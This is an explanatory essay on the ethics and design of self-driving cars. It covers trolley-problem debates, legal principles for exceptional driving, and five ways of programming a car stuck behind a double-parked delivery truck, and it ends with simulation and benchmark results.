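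Competition could leave everybody worse off. Suppose a selfish setting removes 1 unit of risk a year from a car's passengers and adds 3 units to people outside it. Each buyer has a reason to choose the setting, but if everybody does, each person's yearly risk falls by 1 unit as a passenger and rises by an average of 3 units because of other people's cars, a net increase of 2. No single buyer can fix this by choosing a car without the setting, but a standard that binds every manufacturer could.

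In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014), Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, describes a less fanciful case than Kaplan's bridge. An automated car has stopped at a crosswalk for a pedestrian, and a distracted driver is approaching from behind at 30 mph. The automated car could move into the next lane, but the other driver might then hit the pedestrian. If it stays, it will absorb much of the impact, and its passengers will probably be hurt less than the pedestrian would have been.

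Goodall thinks a strictly utilitarian car would stay even if the crash paralysed its passenger, as long as this saved the pedestrian's life. He expects most people to find that unacceptable, though most would presumably accept a bruise. It is hard to say how much risk between those extremes a passenger should bear for a stranger.

Goodall also warns that a law on this question could be hard to enforce. A manufacturer could make its software slightly too protective of passengers, and the model might become known for this without any advertising. The software might be so complex that nobody could prove the bias was intentional. He therefore suggests that government or the industry itself test how cars behave. Some writers would rather let each owner choose the car's moral settings, but Goodall points out that buyers tend to keep the default, so the manufacturer could unintentionally end up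 choosing for everyone.

### Are trolley problems a distraction?

Brooks calls the trolley problem, as applied to cars, "a made up question". He argues that neither his readers nor anyone they know has ever had to choose which group of people to drive into and kill, so he expects self-driving cars never to face the choice either. He adds that cars can't tell nuns from robbers, so they couldn't follow a ranking of victims even if society agreed on one. He thinks engineers should concentrate on making cars safe, above all by training them to recognise the many unusual things on real roads.

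One reply is that even very rare events add up. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case came up once every 12 billion miles, which is only a supposition, there would be about 1,000 a year. Brooks says that road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, so if each of the 1,000 cases killed one person, they would account for 0.08% of those deaths. On these figures, Brooks is wrong to call the problem non-existent but right that engineers have more urgent work.

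Another reply is that the software will do something in an emergency whether or not anybody has thought about it. In the World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically* (2016), a couch falls off a truck in front of a self-driving car on a Los Angeles freeway. A heavy truck is too close behind for the car to brake. A sport-utility vehicle on the left could probably withstand a collision, but a sedan on the right might not. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, says people have to think about such decisions or program them in advance.

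In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, Goodall (2016) makes a related point about blame. He imagines a drunken man who trips and falls in front of a driverless car, which kills him. If a human had been driving, people would call it an accident, because no reasonable person could have swerved in time. Software is harder to excuse, because its designers had years to consider what it should do. Still, neither Lin's example nor Goodall's proves that a car must compare victims, since designers could also decide in advance that it should brake hard and stay in its lane.

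Brooks takes seriously one moral question, how safe driverless cars must be before people allow them. He predicts that Americans will reject cars that kill even ten people a year, although human drivers kill 35,000, and that people will die because of the delay. He calls this rejection irrational, which is a judgement about how to distribute risk, so he objects to reasoning about imaginary accidents rather than to ethics as a whole.

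The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives better reasons for moving on from trolley cases in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018). He rejects the argument from rarity, but he doubts that the cases make physical sense. A trolley case requires a collision that the car can't avoid, yet also enough control for the car to choose whom it hits. At low speed the car may have that control, but its passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, so the choice is no longer between one death and another. At a speed that would certainly kill the passenger, the car probably can't choose. The cases also assume that the outcome of each option is known, whereas a real car has only probabilities.

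Himmelreich also objects on political grounds. A trolley case calls for one person's moral judgement, but people who disagree deeply about the answer have to share the same roads, so the real question is how a society should settle such disagreements. He still thinks trolley cases are useful for teaching and for studying moral principles, although in a shorter essay, *Ethical challenges self-driving cars will face every day*, he calls extreme situations "a distraction". In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends likewise complain that accident programming has dominated a field that also includes responsibility for crashes and the fate of displaced drivers.

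These arguments don't support keeping ethics out of self-driving cars. Himmelreich thinks that a crosswalk with a poor view raises harder questions than a trolley case. Human drivers slow down by feel, each a little differently, but software needs an exact speed, and every car that runs it will use that speed at every similar crosswalk.

Suppose a slower approach adds two seconds each time and prevents one injury in 10 million approaches. Over 10 million approaches, the delay adds up to about 5,556 hours. A company that sets the speed for all its cars is deciding whether preventing one injury is worth that much of other people's time, even if nobody there does the calculation, whereas an individual driver never makes the decision on that scale.

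Programming cars to copy human drivers still raises ethical questions. Himmelreich cites research suggesting that the way drivers yield to pedestrians varies with the pedestrian's age, race and income. The law can also create bad incentives. American courts base damages partly on lost income, so a manufacturer could save money by making its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

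*Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (Santoni de Sio, 2016), a white paper for the Dutch road authority, recommends designing the whole transport system so that tragic dilemmas don't arise. Lower speeds near crosswalks would do more to prevent them than any rule for choosing victims.

### Does the law already contain the answers?

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, worked with colleagues from Ford on an answer that needs no new moral theory. They argue in D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, that driving rests on a social contract. Its terms include the traffic code, court decisions and the duty of care, which obliges every driver to take reasonable care not to harm others. Exceptional situations are those in which a car can't obey the traffic code and meet its duty to everybody at once. For these the paper gives four principles:

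- **Principle 0:** The car keeps a strict duty of care to each road user, and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** It may break a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful action would avoid it, obeying would lead to greater harm, and the action breaches no duty to anyone else.
- **Principle 2A:** Otherwise it obeys every explicit traffic rule.
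- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule calls for judgement, it chooses manoeuvres that help traffic move, provided they bring no unreasonable risk.

The legal basis for Principle 1 is the necessity defence, which lets a court excuse someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. D'Amato and colleagues quote a California judge who wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

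These principles deal with two cases that seemed to call for general competence. Some traffic codes ban crossing into the opposite lane except to avoid a hazard or obstruction. Under Principle 2B, engineers may count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction, so a motorist who passes Kaplan's delivery truck might not be breaking a rule. A Texas court has also held that drivers commit no offence if they prudently leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist, so a self-driving car there doesn't have to stop for a branch to obey the law.

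However, they disagree with Kaplan about speeding, and find no legal defence for going faster just because everyone else does. They add that if automated cars strictly obey the traffic code, lawmakers can change the cars' behaviour by changing the code. This is an attractive form of public control, but it doesn't show that a car doing 55 mph is safe in Kaplan's 75 mph traffic. If Kaplan is right about the danger, their answer is to ask regulators for a different limit, and the car has to drive at 55 until then.

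Gerdes also claims to have solved the trolley problem for cars. He says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that a car should settle a conflict with the person who caused it, without involving anybody else. If a cyclist suddenly enters its lane, the car does everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, but it doesn't swerve into an oncoming car whose driver did nothing wrong. People who follow the rules would then have nothing to fear. The car also wouldn't have to predict who would suffer more in each crash, which Gerdes considers practically impossible.

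This has a drawback, because D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however slight. Taken literally, their definition would require the car to hit the cyclist rather than scrape an oncoming truck whose driver would be unhurt. Gerdes can reply that nobody knows in advance whether a scrape will become a more serious crash, which is convincing at 60 mph but much less so at 10 mph.

Relying on the law is also awkward in Goodall's example of the stopped car. American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so the car could lawfully pull away and let the distracted driver hit the pedestrian. Goodall notes that many people see this as a defect in the law, and that many European and Latin American countries penalise those who fail to help. If a car's ethics are simply the local law, whether it should shield the pedestrian depends on the country it is in.

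The cyclist example shows what the legal approach can and can't settle. D'Amato and colleagues would give the car a minimum distance to each road user, based on speed, road conditions and the kind of road user. If holding position brought the car too close to the cyclist, it couldn't pass there. If both positions respected both distances, the law wouldn't determine whether 7 is better than 8. Whoever sets the minimum distance has already traded some of the cyclist's safety for other people's time.

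Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, want public bodies to make ethical trade-offs explicit. They argue that traffic rules written for people rely on phrases such as "due care", and that nobody can write a rule for every eventuality. Training on examples doesn't solve this, because rare accidents provide few examples and the car never acquires the values behind them. They propose using "ethical goal functions", formulas that score outcomes, alongside traffic rules. Governments would define these functions with help from citizens, and they could differ by region. A car might then mount the pavement or exceed the speed limit if the formula scored that as safer.

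Both approaches aim to let people hold the car to account, but Gerdes trusts existing law to supply most of the standard, while Reed and colleagues want a new one. Gerdes's approach is easier to start with because courts and legislatures have already done much of the work. Reed and colleagues have the better answer for questions the law leaves open, such as how far the car should stay from the cyclist, because someone has to turn "reasonable" into a number under either approach.

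### Moral choices without a moral agent

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins object to the more ambitious project of making machines that are themselves moral agents. They argue that the usual reasons for doing so fail. One common reason is that a machine that can hurt people needs morality to prevent it. But a circular saw can hurt people too, and a blade guard makes it safer without giving it morality. Another is that machines will face moral situations nobody foresaw, but that might equally be a reason to keep them out of such situations.

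Brooks is just as sceptical. Many people have asked him whether his robots obey Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. He answers that no robot understands the world well enough to know when each law applies, and that Asimov used the laws to create plots in which they went wrong.

These criticisms don't apply to Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, which multiplies probabilities by harms and applies weights that people chose, so the moral judgement is theirs. Santoni de Sio asks designers to preserve "meaningful human control", so that automation brings no unacceptable new dangers and people remain responsible for accidents. A car can meet that demand with a good deal of ethics built in. The criticisms have more force against Kaplan's hope that machines will use general principles to "guide their own behavior", because it is less clear whose judgement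 the car would be carrying out.

### What the German and European reports advised

In 2017, a German government ethics commission on automated driving said that software must not choose between potential victims by features such as age or sex, or offset one victim against another, but that programming to reduce the overall number of injuries could be acceptable. Geisslinger and colleagues read the commission's code as support for balancing risks. The ban on choosing victims is compatible with balancing risks if one separates picking a victim in an unavoidable crash from lowering everybody's risk beforehand. Nobody is a victim yet when the car passes the cyclist, so the code seems to permit either position.

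The European Commission's expert group made 20 recommendations in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, it treated dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and called for shared ethical principles. It also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. This favours moving over in the cyclist example, because the cyclist and the driver then face 4 units each instead of 6 and 1.

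Reed and colleagues quote the European group's first recommendation, which sets a minimum standard that automated cars should not increase physical harm to their users or other road users, compared with a suitable benchmark for conventional driving. A fleet that protected its passengers by endangering everyone else would fail this test. The fourth recommendation calls for careful thought about when a car may break traffic rules, but the group left that question open. Gerdes and his colleagues think the necessity defence already settles it.

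### Better rules or general competence?

The arguments that survive the objections mostly concern weights, limits and defaults that people can choose and write down, so they support better rules more than general social competence. A risk formula does have one property Kaplan wanted, in that it works in situations nobody listed. A planner can compare two paths around a fallen wardrobe even if no engineer considered wardrobes. But this generality isn't social, because the same planner may be unable to interpret a pedestrian's raised hand as "go ahead".

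Himmelreich's political argument is also a reason to prefer explicit rules. If citizens are to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear for the sake of faster traffic, they need a number they can read, dispute and change, which a learned policy doesn't provide.

Blame seems to be the only part of the ethical case that needs something like general competence. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner can give less weight to the risk of people who break traffic rules, partly to discourage pedestrians from jumping in front of cars that they know will stop. The tests left this principle out because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car. The researchers also admit that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life. A human driver might see the pursuer and understand immediately, but the software may detect only someone who shouldn't be in the road. Engineers could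 avoid the problem by leaving blame out of the formula.

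## A blocked lane programmed in five ways

A delivery truck has stopped on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and a self-driving car pulls up behind it. Kaplan's example is simple enough to work through by hand in five designs: a script, a set of penalties, a ranking of rules, a planner that weighs other drivers' interests, and a learned policy.

Suppose the truck's driver will be away for 300 seconds. The car can wait, squeeze past the truck, or swing out wide. The narrow pass puts the car over the line for 6 seconds and the wide pass for 9. Either pass delays the car by 5 seconds compared with an empty road. These numbers, and the penalties and gains that follow, are illustrative.

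### A line the car may never cross

If the engineer enters "never cross a double yellow line" as a hard constraint, the car waits the full 300 seconds. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated almost the same situation, with an obstacle blocking one lane of a two-lane road. With the lane edges as hard constraints, the simulated car braked to a stop and had no way to continue. They note that the car and the obstacle together then form a larger obstacle for the traffic behind.

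Hard constraints sometimes conflict, so engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the software break a constraint, with a very large penalty, when no available action satisfies all of them. If the truck came into view too late for the car to stop, the slack variable would let the car cross the line at speed instead of hitting the truck. But once the car has stopped, standing still satisfies every constraint, so the car would stay there even if the road were empty and it could cross the line at walking pace.

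Electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports a similar problem on real streets, where passengers and other road users criticised Waymo's driverless taxis for standing for minutes behind badly parked vehicles. That doesn't prove that Waymo had made the line a hard constraint, because a very high penalty for crossing it would look the same from outside. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo product manager Chris Ludwick used a stopped delivery truck to show how traffic rules can conflict. A car shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but it shouldn't obstruct traffic either. Futurism reports that Waymo's cars now pass such trucks.

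### Putting a price on the line

Gerdes and Thornton recommend treating collision avoidance as a hard constraint and traffic rules as soft costs. They argue that people already treat traffic law as a cost. Human drivers roll through stop signs and cross double yellow lines to pass double-parked vehicles, which suggests they weigh the law against saving time and keeping traffic moving.

Their basic cost function has two terms. One sums the squared distances between the car's path and the desired path, and the other sums the changes in steering angle. The engineer multiplies each term by a weight. A larger weight on steering makes the ride smoother but lets the car drift further from the desired path. Engineers can add a term for anything the software can estimate, such as delay, time over the line or closeness to the truck.

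Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each second of delay and 20 points for each second over the line. The clearance penalty for passing close to the truck is 100 points for the narrow pass and 20 for the wide one.

| | Delay | Over the line | Clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Narrow pass | 5 | 120 | 100 | 225 |
| Wide pass | 5 | 180 | 20 | 205 |

The planner chooses the wide pass, but it would wait if it predicted that the truck would move within 205 seconds. That threshold comes mostly from an engineer's judgement that one second on the wrong side of the road is as bad as twenty seconds of waiting, rather than from a written rule about how long to wait. This is a social judgement that no highway code contains.

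Changing a weight can have odd effects. Suppose the engineer raises the penalty for being over the line from 20 points a second to 30, to discourage crossing. Waiting still carries a penalty of 300, but the wide pass now totals 295 and the narrow one 285. The car still crosses the line, but now it passes closer to the truck. It will wait only if the penalty rises above 32.5 points a second.

The engineer also has to decide whose delay counts. If four cars are queuing behind the car and their time counts equally, each second of waiting adds 5 points instead of 1. The wide pass then totals 225 points (25 for delay, 180 for the line and 20 for clearance), so the car pulls out if it expects to wait more than 45 seconds.

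The planner has to estimate how long the truck will stay. In this example, the truck is either queuing and will move in 20 seconds, or parked and will stay for 300. If the software gives each possibility a 50% chance, the expected wait is 160 seconds and the car waits. At a 70% chance that the truck is parked, the expected wait is 216 seconds and the car passes. A planner that compared paths only over the next ten seconds would never pass, because it would count 10 points for waiting and at least 205 for passing every time it compared them.

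### When a car is coming the other way

The safety limit has to be separate from these penalties. Gerdes and Thornton explain that penalizing a collision a million times more than a sharp turn can cause numerical problems and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. It works better to rule out paths that lead to a collision and then compare the penalties for the rest.

If an oncoming car is 150 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), and the self-driving car would pass the truck at 5 metres a second, the gap between the two cars closes at 20 metres a second. The wide pass takes 9 seconds and needs 180 metres, so the limit rules it out. The narrow pass takes 6 seconds and needs 120 metres, which leaves 30 metres to spare.

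With only three options to compare, the planner now picks the narrow pass, because 225 is less than 300. But the oncoming car will be gone in 10 seconds, and waiting for it before passing wide scores 10 + 205, or 215 points, which is lower than 225 and also safer. The planner can find that option only if the engineer has included it in the search.

The 30 metres to spare also depend on predicting the oncoming driver's speed. If the driver speeds up to 20 metres a second, the gap closes at 25 metres a second, and the 6-second pass uses up all 150 metres. The time needed for the pass is uncertain too, especially when the obstacle is moving. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a Waymo taxi in San Francisco crossed a double yellow line to pass some cyclists and drove at least a block on the wrong side. The company said the taxi had started to pass them but stayed in the oncoming lane too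 long.

Gerdes and Thornton don't want the car to cross the line as readily on every road. In their simulations, the car passed on the left where the road was marked for passing. Where the oncoming lane was too dangerous, such as where the view was poor, it could use the shoulder instead. Gerdes has since taken a stricter view of traffic law in general, although the principles he published with D'Amato and colleagues still allow a car to pass a double-parked truck.

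### Ranking the rules

With soft costs, enough delay will outweigh any amount of time over the line. Ranked rules prevent this. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a version that they used in self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule scores a path 0 if the path obeys it, and higher the more the path breaks it. To compare two paths under a complete ranking, the software finds the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ and chooses the path with the lower score on that rule, regardless of how the paths score on lower-ranked rules.

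In the blocked lane, "do not collide" comes first. If the road is clear and only the narrow pass breaks the clearance rule, the order of the other three rules determines what the car does.

| Order below "do not collide" | Result |
|---|---|
| Line, clearance, delay | The car waits |
| Delay, clearance, line | The car passes wide |
| Delay, line, clearance | The car passes narrowly |

Censi and colleagues ran their planner on a similar case, where a stationary vehicle left just enough room to pass within the lane. When they ranked lane-keeping above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. When they reversed the ranking, the path crossed the lane boundary and left more room.

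If staying behind the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car will wait whether the delay is five minutes or three hours. If the order is reversed, the car will cross to save a single second, so it would overtake a truck that was going to move in 6 seconds because passing takes only 5. An engineer could count delay as a violation only after the first minute, but that brings back the kind of threshold that soft costs produce.

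Adding an exception to the rule about the line works better. The engineer keeps the cautious order, which ranks the line above clearance and delay, but time over the line now scores 0 if the vehicle ahead has been stationary for 30 seconds and the oncoming lane is clear. All three options then tie on the line. Waiting and the wide pass also tie on clearance, so the car passes wide because that causes less delay. If a truck ahead stopped only ten seconds ago, the exception doesn't apply and the car waits.

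Exceptions do create extra work. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the very bottom of the list never reverses an earlier preference between two paths, but adding one higher up can. The exception for trucks changes a rule near the top, so engineers would have to check old cases again.

The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules within a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that about 200 would cover all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs that might conflict, but they plan to sort the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which make only 66 pairs. If the estimate is right, Kaplan's worry about endless exceptions looks exaggerated for traffic rules. But it is only a developer's forecast, and unwritten courtesies may be harder to count.

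The ranking can also determine which vehicle the car hits. In another test, Censi and colleagues fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to brake and so hit at a lower speed. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road, even though the impact was harder. Censi and colleagues think engineers shouldn't settle such priorities alone, and want national or global regulation to set them after public debate.

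### Weighing the other driver's time

Suppose an oncoming driver reaches the truck just as the self-driving car is ready to pull out, and both are moving slowly enough to stop safely. One of them has to wait. The costs in the table include the self-driving car's delay but not the other driver's.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, include the other driver by using social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much someone cares about another person's gain compared with their own. They express it as an angle, φ:

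value of an action = cos φ × own gain + sin φ × other person's gain

At 0° a person counts only their own gain, at 45° they count both people's gains equally, and at 90° they count only the other person's. A negative angle describes a competitive person, who benefits from the other's loss.

Suppose going first saves the car 3 seconds and delays the other driver by 6, and yielding is worth 0. At 0°, going first is worth 3, so the selfish car goes. At 45°, it is worth 0.71 × 3 − 0.71 × 6, or about −2.1, so the prosocial car yields. The car starts to yield at about 27°, so it can give some weight to other people and still go first. At −45°, going first is worth about 6.4, because the car counts the other driver's delay as a gain. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, a 2022 paper on yielding to pedestrians, excludes such cars by using only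 angles from 0° to 90°.

The planner must also predict what the other driver will do. For each of several angles, it works out the path a driver with that angle would take and compares it with the path the sensors record. If the oncoming car slows down, a prosocial angle will probably fit best. The planner then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody could do better by changing only their own plan. If the other driver is already making room, going first barely inconveniences them further, so even a prosocial car can go.

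This method reduced the error in predicting drivers' paths by up to 25% on 92 recorded human merges, but Schwarting and colleagues tested the car's own behaviour only in simulation. In one recorded merge, the estimated angle of a driver on the highway changed from selfish to prosocial within about three seconds as the driver dropped back to make room, then returned to selfish once the other car had merged. Psychologists usually treat social value orientation as a personal trait, so an angle that changes this fast seems to describe the manoeuvre more than the driver's character, though it can still be useful for prediction.

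When there are several other drivers, *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) averages their rewards. Suppose one driver would lose 6 seconds and three others would lose nothing. The average loss is 1.5 seconds, so going first is worth about 1.1 to a car at 45°, and it goes. Without the other three, it would have yielded to the same driver. Adding up the losses would avoid this, but then a long queue of slightly delayed drivers could keep the car waiting indefinitely.

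Somebody also has to choose the car's angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set it, or it could change with the situation and become more competitive in a merge. A user setting would give each owner a reason to choose a selfish car, which is the problem Kaplan and Goodall worry about. The formula has no term for right of way. The oncoming driver is in the correct lane, but a car at 0° takes the gap unless the engineer adds a separate rule.

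### Learning from human drivers

To build the simplest kind of learned policy, developers record what the sensors detected and what human drivers did at each moment. A neural network turns the sensor data into steering and speed commands through multiplication and addition with millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers until the commands are close to what the drivers did. If most of the recorded drivers went round parked trucks with flashing hazard lights, the car will probably do the same.

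Engineers can't find the reason the car passes in the code, because the code only multiplies and adds, and it is the same whether the car passes or waits. They could still erase the hazard lights from a recording and run the network again. If the car now waits, the lights mattered in that scene. But this doesn't give them a rule to correct. To change the behaviour, they would have to add examples or change the training, then check that nothing else had got worse.

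The choice of examples matters too. Suppose a recorded driver waits 30 seconds behind a truck before pulling out, and the system stores ten moments a second. The recording then contains 300 moments of standing still for each moment of starting to move. A network that always stayed put would match the driver more than 99% of the time but never pass the truck. Developers have to correct for this, for example by giving more weight to the moments when drivers change what they are doing.

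Other systems learn by trial and error in simulation, where the software receives a numerical reward for good results. People make the social choice when they write the reward. *RACE-SM* (2024), for example, builds social value orientation into the reward for a car that learns to join a highway. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) proposes that automated cars also learn to influence human drivers for the benefit of the whole group. On the blocked road, an oncoming automated car might slow down to let the stuck car out. This may be good for traffic overall, but it would also force the human drivers behind the automated car to slow down without giving them a say.

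In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and expect society to demand one in a billion from self-driving cars. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, they estimate, which they consider impractical.

### Checking any of the designs against a safe distance

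Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas for when two cars are dangerously close and what each must then do. It doesn't determine whether passing the truck is polite or worthwhile. Intel's software version takes in a list of nearby objects and limits the car's commands, so engineers can use it to check any of the five kinds of planner.

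For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind has a response time t, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or more. The car in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The formula covers a bad case in which the car in front brakes hard just as the car behind is speeding up.

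Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests a response time of 1 second for the automated car, with a = 3.5, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, the distance is 15 + 1.75 + 42.8 − 14.1, or about 45 metres. A common German rule of thumb, half the speed in km/h, would give 27 metres. Other drivers may well move into a 45-metre gap. If the car behind could be relied on not to accelerate during its response time, 29 metres would be enough.

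*Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 study, used theorem-proving software to confirm that the rule for cars in line prevents collisions. The proof holds only within the model, which assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, and using that figure for B would add nearly 5 metres to the required gap. With no limit on B, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to set these values.

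RSS also covers a car that crosses into the oncoming lane to overtake. Both cars must have room to stop, even if each speeds up during its response time. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* sets a lower braking rate for the driver in the correct lane than for the one who has crossed over. Intel suggests rates of 3 and 4 metres per second squared, respectively, and a response time of 2 seconds for the other driver. The difference in rates reflects a social norm that whoever leaves their lane should do more to prevent a crash.

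With these values, the two cars on the blocked road need about 133 metres between them, 118 for the oncoming car to stop and 16 for the self-driving one (figures are rounded). They start 150 metres apart, so the self-driving car can pull out safely. But the gap closes at 20 metres a second, and less than a second later RSS would require the car to brake in the wrong lane, so the planner has to look ahead. Even the 6-second pass uses up 120 metres of the gap, so the car needs 120 + 133, or 253 metres, to complete it safely. RSS therefore rules out the narrow pass that the simpler limit allowed.

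At 15 metres a second, an oncoming car takes about 17 seconds to cover 253 metres. Gaps that long may be rare on a busy street, so the self-driving car could wait almost as long as the scripted one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to avoid such overcautious driving, which requires assuming less extreme behaviour by other drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a particular society accepts, so no proof can determine where to draw it.

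### People the calculations leave out

All these calculations leave out the delivery driver, who could step out from in front of the truck at any moment. At 5 metres a second, with a 1-second response and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 8 metres to stop. A human motorist who saw the delivery driver leave with a parcel would expect him back and drive past slowly. An engineer could add a lower speed limit beside parked delivery vehicles, but would have to think of the danger first.

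Some drivers behind the self-driving car might also follow it around the truck without a clear view of the oncoming lane, while others might lose patience and overtake it as it waits. The table of costs can't show how many would do either.

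## Tests in simulation and on benchmarks

Tests of scripted and learned driving in simulated traffic have had mixed results. In one experiment, simulated drivers developed road conventions that nobody had programmed. On a widely used benchmark, controlling the car with a short formula worked better than using networks trained on human driving.

### Conventions that nobody wrote

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated drivers by trial and error at crossroads, on a highway and on maps of real intersections. A driver gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road. Smaller penalties discouraged slow progress and jerky control. When two cars crashed, both drivers lost the same amount, whoever was to blame. The reward included no terms for lanes, signals or giving way.

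The drivers learned seven conventions anyway: stopping at traffic lights, keeping to lanes, letting whoever reached a junction first leave first, signalling to the car behind, sorting themselves into fast and slow lanes, keeping a safe distance, and slowing down for people on a crosswalk. They respected the order of arrival about 85% of the time. They kept a safe following distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in recorded traffic, so they broke that convention about three and a half times as often as people did.

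Limited vision and crowding were the main causes of these habits. Each driver sensed its surroundings through a simulated lidar with a range of 50 metres, and the researchers blanked out some of its beams at random. A driver with a clear view could often cross safely on red, so it had little need for the light. With a quarter or half of the beams missing, drivers kept to their lanes more consistently, but with three-quarters missing they saw too little to learn well. A driver alone at a crossroads ignored the signals, a few drivers together circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, and eight settled into two lanes on the right-hand side of the road.

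This is good evidence that some norms have a pattern software can find without being given a list. But a learned convention may not be the local one. On the simulated highway, the faster cars moved to the right, which is the side for slower cars in countries that drive on the right. Pal and colleagues had to watch the trained drivers to find out which signal value the drivers treated as red. A robot in a real city has to adopt the conventions already there, so somebody must still tell it what they are or train it on local behaviour.

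It was also easier for the simulated drivers to settle on shared conventions than it would be for human drivers. They all ran the same network, and training aimed to maximise their total reward, whereas a human driver in a hurry cares mostly about their own car. The seven conventions all help traffic flow or prevent crashes. Nothing in this reward would teach a driver to wave somebody through out of pity, as Brooks's neighbours in Central Square sometimes do.

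### A formula that beat the learned planners

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports a contrary result. It compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In each of 1,118 scenes, all 15 seconds long, a planner controls one car and is scored from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and avoiding collisions. The score usually drops to zero if the car causes a crash, leaves the road, drives against the traffic or makes no progress.

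The simplest entrant was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old that sets a car's acceleration:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* a safety margin. Engineers choose a and δ by hand. With a = 1 m/s² and δ = 4, a car at half its target speed and with a gap of twice the margin accelerates at about 0.7 m/s². If the gap shrinks to half the margin, the car brakes at about 3.1 m/s².

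IDM scored 76 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 77 when they reacted. The best learned planner scored 73 and 72 in the same two tests. Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, which runs IDM at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, simulates the 15 resulting paths for four seconds, and picks the one it rates highest. If even that path is likely to end in a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. PDM-Closed scored 93 and 92. A version with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams, but that component changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never acts on.

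Most of the learned planners were trained to predict what the human driver would do next, which is a different task from driving. One of them scored 86 for prediction but 50 for driving in replayed traffic, while IDM scored 38 for prediction and 76 for driving. Much of the gap arises because small errors move the car to positions the human never occupied, where the planner's next prediction is worse. In one example, the car ends up off the road.

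PDM-Closed had an advantage because its scoring function for choosing paths closely resembles the benchmark's own. It also can't change lanes. It can only follow the centre of its lane or a line one metre to either side, so it would stay behind Kaplan's delivery truck. A planner can evidently win this competition without solving the problem Kaplan used to make his case.

Dauner and colleagues call PDM-Closed rule-based, but it applies the same formula and penalties everywhere instead of having an instruction for each named situation. Its success is evidence against the claim that a machine must learn from people to drive well, but much weaker evidence about whether a list of rules would be enough.

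### Learned and hybrid planners since 2023

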